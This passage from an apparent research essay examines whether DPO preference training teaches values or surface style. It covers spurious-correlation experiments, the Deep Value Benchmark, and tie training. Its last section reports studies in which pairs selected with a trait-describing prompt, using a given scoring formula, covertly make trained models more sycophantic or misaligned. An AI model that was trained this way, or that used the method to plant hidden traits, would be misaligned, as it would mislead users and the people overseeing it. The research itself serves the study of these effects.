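π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x,y)/β ) × exp( −r(x,y)/β ) = π_ref(y|x)

In the car ban example, training with the opposite reward would restore the original shares whether the first run had rewarded opposition or formality. Being able to reverse a change therefore doesn't show whether the model's position or its style changed.

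The same standard would also make much of pretraining look shallow. In pretraining, Llama 3.3 learned the correct temperature for baking cakes, and Slocum and colleagues replaced it with a false one through further training. Few people would conclude that the model had never really learned the correct temperature.

Durability still matters to a developer who wants a model to stay safe. Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that training an aligned model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards. This accidental loss is more informative than deliberate reversal, because nothing in the new data opposes the old behavior. Maiya and colleagues tested whether their characters survive instructions, but not whether they survive further training. One could fine-tune the loving and poetic versions of Llama on the same ordinary instructions after the preference stage, and measure how fast the loving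 model's advice and the poetic model's imagery fade. If both faded at the same rate, even accidental loss would be little help in determining whether preference training had changed a value or a style.

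## What models learn when a value and a style always appear together

In the training pairs for the loving character in the previous section, the chosen answers favored the good of all living beings and presumably also sounded gentle. A model could therefore meet the training objective by learning the value, the tone or a mixture of both. This is an identification problem because the data fit all three explanations equally well, and more data of the same kind can't rule any of them out.

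Suppose every chosen answer is both kinder and more formal than the rejected one. Let k and f be the sizes of these two differences in the model's representation, and suppose training adjusts one weight for each:

margin = w_k × k + w_f × f

The DPO loss depends only on the total margin, so kindness alone, formality alone or any mixture can achieve the same loss. The mixture the model learns depends on how much the paired answers differ in each trait. Each training step raises w_k in proportion to k and w_f in proportion to f, so if both weights start at zero, kindness and formality contribute to the margin in the ratio k² to f². If the difference in formality is twice as large, formality supplies four-fifths of the margin, and the trained model prefers an unkind, formal answer to a kind, casual one. If the difference in kindness were twice as large instead, the same labels would produce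 the opposite preference.

Real networks don't have one fixed weight per feature, but what they learn from such pairs should also depend on which features they already represented strongly. The value-gap experiment on political stances largely avoided mixing value with style, because one model wrote both answers in similar styles. Delta learning mixes them more, because one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that margins and accuracy on such pairs rose during training without a matching improvement in the model's abilities. It attributes this to systematic signals in the pairs beyond the intended preference.

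### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* tests whether models attribute a user's choices to a value or a surface feature when both fit those choices equally well. The values are six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and five of Schwartz's values, such as tradition. The surface features are 20 contrasts, such as formal versus informal forms of address.

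Each prompt shows 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who always prefers the option with a particular value and a particular surface feature. The test question then swaps the surface features, and the model predicts which option the user would choose.

In one item, a user compares two AI tools for reviewing contracts. One adapts to the user and tries to limit harm to the people involved, but may not correct its past mistakes. The other uses fixed methods and corrects its mistakes. A user who always picks the first kind may care about avoiding harm (the value) or may like adaptive software (the surface feature). The test question offers a tool with fixed methods that limits harm and an adaptive tool that corrects its mistakes. A model that predicts the user will pick the tool that limits harm has followed the value.

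The researchers built 400 combinations of values, features and settings. Using three prompt lengths and ten test questions for each, they put 12,000 questions to nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, all now well behind the best models. On average, the models followed the value in only 30 percent of tests. Guessing would give 50 percent, and every model scored below that.

Longer prompts made almost no difference. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family. The smaller model scored higher in three of five comparisons, and the average gap was 7 points. Telling models explicitly to follow the deeper value raised the rate only to 33 percent. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

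Human checks support the quality of the items. Participants who were told which value a user preferred predicted the matching option in 91 percent of 200 trials. In another check, participants matched options to their intended values and features 98 percent of the time. But participants in these checks knew which values were involved, and none of them did the models' task. A person who had watched someone choose adaptive software 40 times might well predict that they would choose it again. Those choices fit a preference for either the value or the feature, so neither prediction is wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that following the value isn't always the reasonable choice.

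Some of the surface features are also more than style as defined here. For example, whether a legal tool adapts to its user is a property of the product, so an editor couldn't remove it from the description without changing what the user would get.

The main limitation is that the examples are in the prompt and no weights change. The benchmark therefore measures what a model infers about a user, not what it would learn from DPO. A bias toward surface features could still affect preference training indirectly, because language models often label the preference pairs.

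Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, tested six models that serve as judges or reward models. They wrote answers in which stance and style varied independently, then described a user's values and style preferences and asked the models which answer the user would prefer. With a full description, the best models were right less than 75 percent of the time, and when one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their style preferences, models tended to choose the style match. This may be partly because the full descriptions contained about 200 statements about values and only four about style. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99 percent, but the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under those conditions.

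### Safe answers with blue diamonds

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating a value from a style in actual DPO training in *Selective Tie Learning*. They started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model already trained as an assistant, and took 5,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF in which the chosen answer was safe and the rejected answer was unsafe. They then inserted up to eight blue diamond emojis into each answer, so that the safe answer had more diamonds in about 97.5 percent of the pairs.

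By the definitions used here, the diamonds are purely style, because deleting them restores the original text. Choosing a safe answer over a harmful one expresses a value.

After training, the researchers changed how the diamonds were distributed in 1,023 held-out pairs. They counted a pair as correct if DPO had raised the probability of the safe answer by a larger factor than that of the unsafe one. The last column shows the results of a remedy described below.

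| Answer with more diamonds | Correct after ordinary DPO | Correct after DPO with 2,000 "ties" |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the safe one, as in training | 96.1% | 92.6% |
| Either one, at random | 71.1% | 84.0% |
| Usually the unsafe one | about 46% | 75.5% |

When the unsafe answer had more diamonds, the model trained with ordinary DPO favored the safe answer 46 percent of the time, a figure calculated from the two above. Although safety had determined every training label, the model had learned to favor diamonds at least as strongly as safety.

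This is good evidence that when a value and a style always appear together, much of what an aligned model learns from DPO can be the style rather than the value. It doesn't show that the model became less safe in use, because the test ranks existing answers rather than ones the model writes.

Diamonds are also unusually easy to learn. The same symbol appears across pairs, so the updates reinforce one another, whereas safe answers take many different forms. Most real styles, such as a formal tone, vary more than an emoji, so the effect would probably be weaker for them.

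### Why a perfect value can lose to an imperfect style

It may seem odd that the model relied on diamonds at all, since safety predicted the labels perfectly and the diamonds didn't. The likely reason is that the model can't identify the safe answer perfectly. Suppose its internal signal for safety is right 80 percent of the time, while the diamonds point to the safe answer 97.5 percent of the time, with independent errors. The lowest possible loss then comes from adding up the evidence as log-odds:

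- safety signal: log(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39
- diamonds: log(0.975 / 0.025) = 3.66

When the two conflict, following the diamonds works best on the training data. Following the safety signal would work better only if it were right more than 97.5 percent of the time. A model may therefore learn the style because it recognizes the value less reliably, even if the labelers cared only about the value.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, make a more general claim. They analyze a simplified model with fixed features and small margins, and argue that DPO will generally put some weight on an irrelevant feature even with unlimited data. With one value and one style, their solution makes the weight on style proportional to

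S_vv × m_s − S_vs × m_v

Here m_v and m_s are the average differences in value and style between chosen and rejected answers, S_vv is the average squared difference in value, and S_vs is the average product of the two differences. The weight is zero only if the two terms cancel.

But they do cancel if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on the value, and the model represents that value perfectly. The best solution then gives style no weight. The claim about unlimited data therefore requires at least one of these conditions to fail. The last surely does, since no real model represents kindness or safety perfectly, but the problem should shrink as models represent the value more accurately.

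The experiments show that more training data doesn't always help. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' plainer account of the paper, describes a small neural network trained on artificial data. When the researchers reversed the correlation between relevant and irrelevant features, the network's accuracy stayed at about 25 percent, whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

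Larger models aren't necessarily less prone to this problem. In another test from *Selective Tie Learning*, models learned to recommend hotels from pairs in which the better hotel usually also had a larger lobby and a newer building. When these irrelevant details favored the worse hotel, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct ranked 30.5 percent of pairs correctly and Qwen3-4B-Instruct only 12.7 percent. The Qwen result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about size.

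### Training on ties

The remedy in the table is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in style, with the winner picked at random. If m is the margin between the two answers, the average loss over both possible labels is

−½ × ( log σ(m) + log σ(−m) )

which is lowest when m is zero. Training on ties therefore pushes the model toward indifference between the two styles. In the diamond experiment, each tie paired a safe answer with the same answer stripped of its diamonds.

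Adding 2,000 ties raised accuracy from about 46 to 75.5 percent when the diamonds pointed the wrong way. Adding them also slightly lowered accuracy on pairs like the original training data, where the diamonds had been useful.

Ties worked much less well as a later correction. When Moya and colleagues continued training the model that had already learned to favor diamonds, its accuracy with randomly placed diamonds rose from 71.1 to 81.7 percent. But its sensitivity to diamonds, measured as the average squared margin on held-out ties, also rose, from 20.7 to 24.7. Training the original assistant with ties from the start gave a sensitivity of 0.7. Better accuracy on separated pairs therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped responding to the style.

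One reader of the researchers' account objected that ties only weaken the correlation in the data. Another pointed out that someone still has to judge which answers are equally good. The researchers accept that ties can't improve on the best available judgment. This limit is serious if the unwanted feature is "looks good to a judge", but much less serious if it is style. An editor can rewrite loving advice in a brisk voice, and pairing the two versions as a tie would discourage the model from learning a gentle tone in place of the value.

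### Opinions from neutral conversations

A value and a style can also go together among raters, since those from one country may share political opinions as well as tastes in writing. "Subliminal preference transfer" would occur if training on their choices between neutral answers also moved a model toward their opinions.

*Do LLMs learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback* describes a test of this idea on PRISM, whose conversations also have ratings. The researchers removed conversations about values and politics and kept about 600 pairs of answers each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. The answers in each pair differed by at least two rating points. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small base model, on each country's pairs.

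They then compared each model's answers to up to 2,556 international survey questions with the answers people in each country had given. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 would be a perfect match. A model's "own-country advantage" was its similarity to its own country minus its average similarity to the other three.

The advantage was +0.022 for the American model, +0.021 for the British one, −0.033 for the Chilean one and −0.016 for the Mexican one. All four confidence intervals included zero, so the study found no reliable transfer of opinions.

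Even the small positive values were probably not caused by the raters. All four models scored about 0.74 on American and British opinions and 0.70 to 0.72 on Chilean and Mexican ones. Four identical models with those scores would show an "advantage" of about +0.02 for the first two countries and a disadvantage for the others. Comparing different models on the same country's opinions avoids this problem, and those differences were tiny. On Chilean opinions, for example, the British model scored 0.0024 higher than the Chilean one.

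The evidence that DPO passed on the raters' style is weak, as is the evidence that it passed on their values, so the results don't show that it passed on style alone. Across 290 answers to neutral prompts, the American and British models differed reliably on three of 22 features: colons, question marks and variety of vocabulary. Each difference was less than 0.3 standard deviations, and about one in 20 such tests would come out positive by chance. A classifier that used all 22 features identified the right model 52.7 percent of the time, with a spread of 9.6 points across test splits, which is no better than guessing.

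We therefore can't conclude much about aligned models from the null result. The experiment used a tiny base model and a short training run, and 600 pairs may have been too few to teach the model even the raters' taste in prose.

### Hidden traits in selected pairs

Preference pairs can pass on hidden traits other than Olmo's sycophantic agreement. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) tests whether labels can pass on a hidden preference for an animal. DPO passed on the preferences for cats and lions more strongly than SFT, though DPO used up to 30,000 examples and SFT only 10,000. A second round of DPO had a weaker effect overall.

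*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives a closer comparison, because it starts from an existing preference dataset. It uses a selection method from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. A small assistant, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, scores every pair with and without a system prompt s that describes a trait such as sycophancy:

score = ( log p(y⁺|x,s) − log p(y⁻|x,s) ) − ( log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x) )

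The score is high if the prompt makes the assistant favor the chosen answer more than it otherwise would. The researchers used this score to pick 25,000 pairs from about 740,000, then trained several other models on them with DPO. All of these models were more sycophantic than the same models before DPO and than models trained on a random subset of the same data. Selecting pairs with a prompt for misaligned behavior had the same kind of effect.

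These results are compatible with the PRISM study. Choosing 25,000 pairs for their effect on one trait concentrates a signal that may be very faint in each pair. Sorting 600 pairs by the rater's country does not concentrate a signal in this way, and any hints of opinion in those pairs may conflict and largely cancel out.
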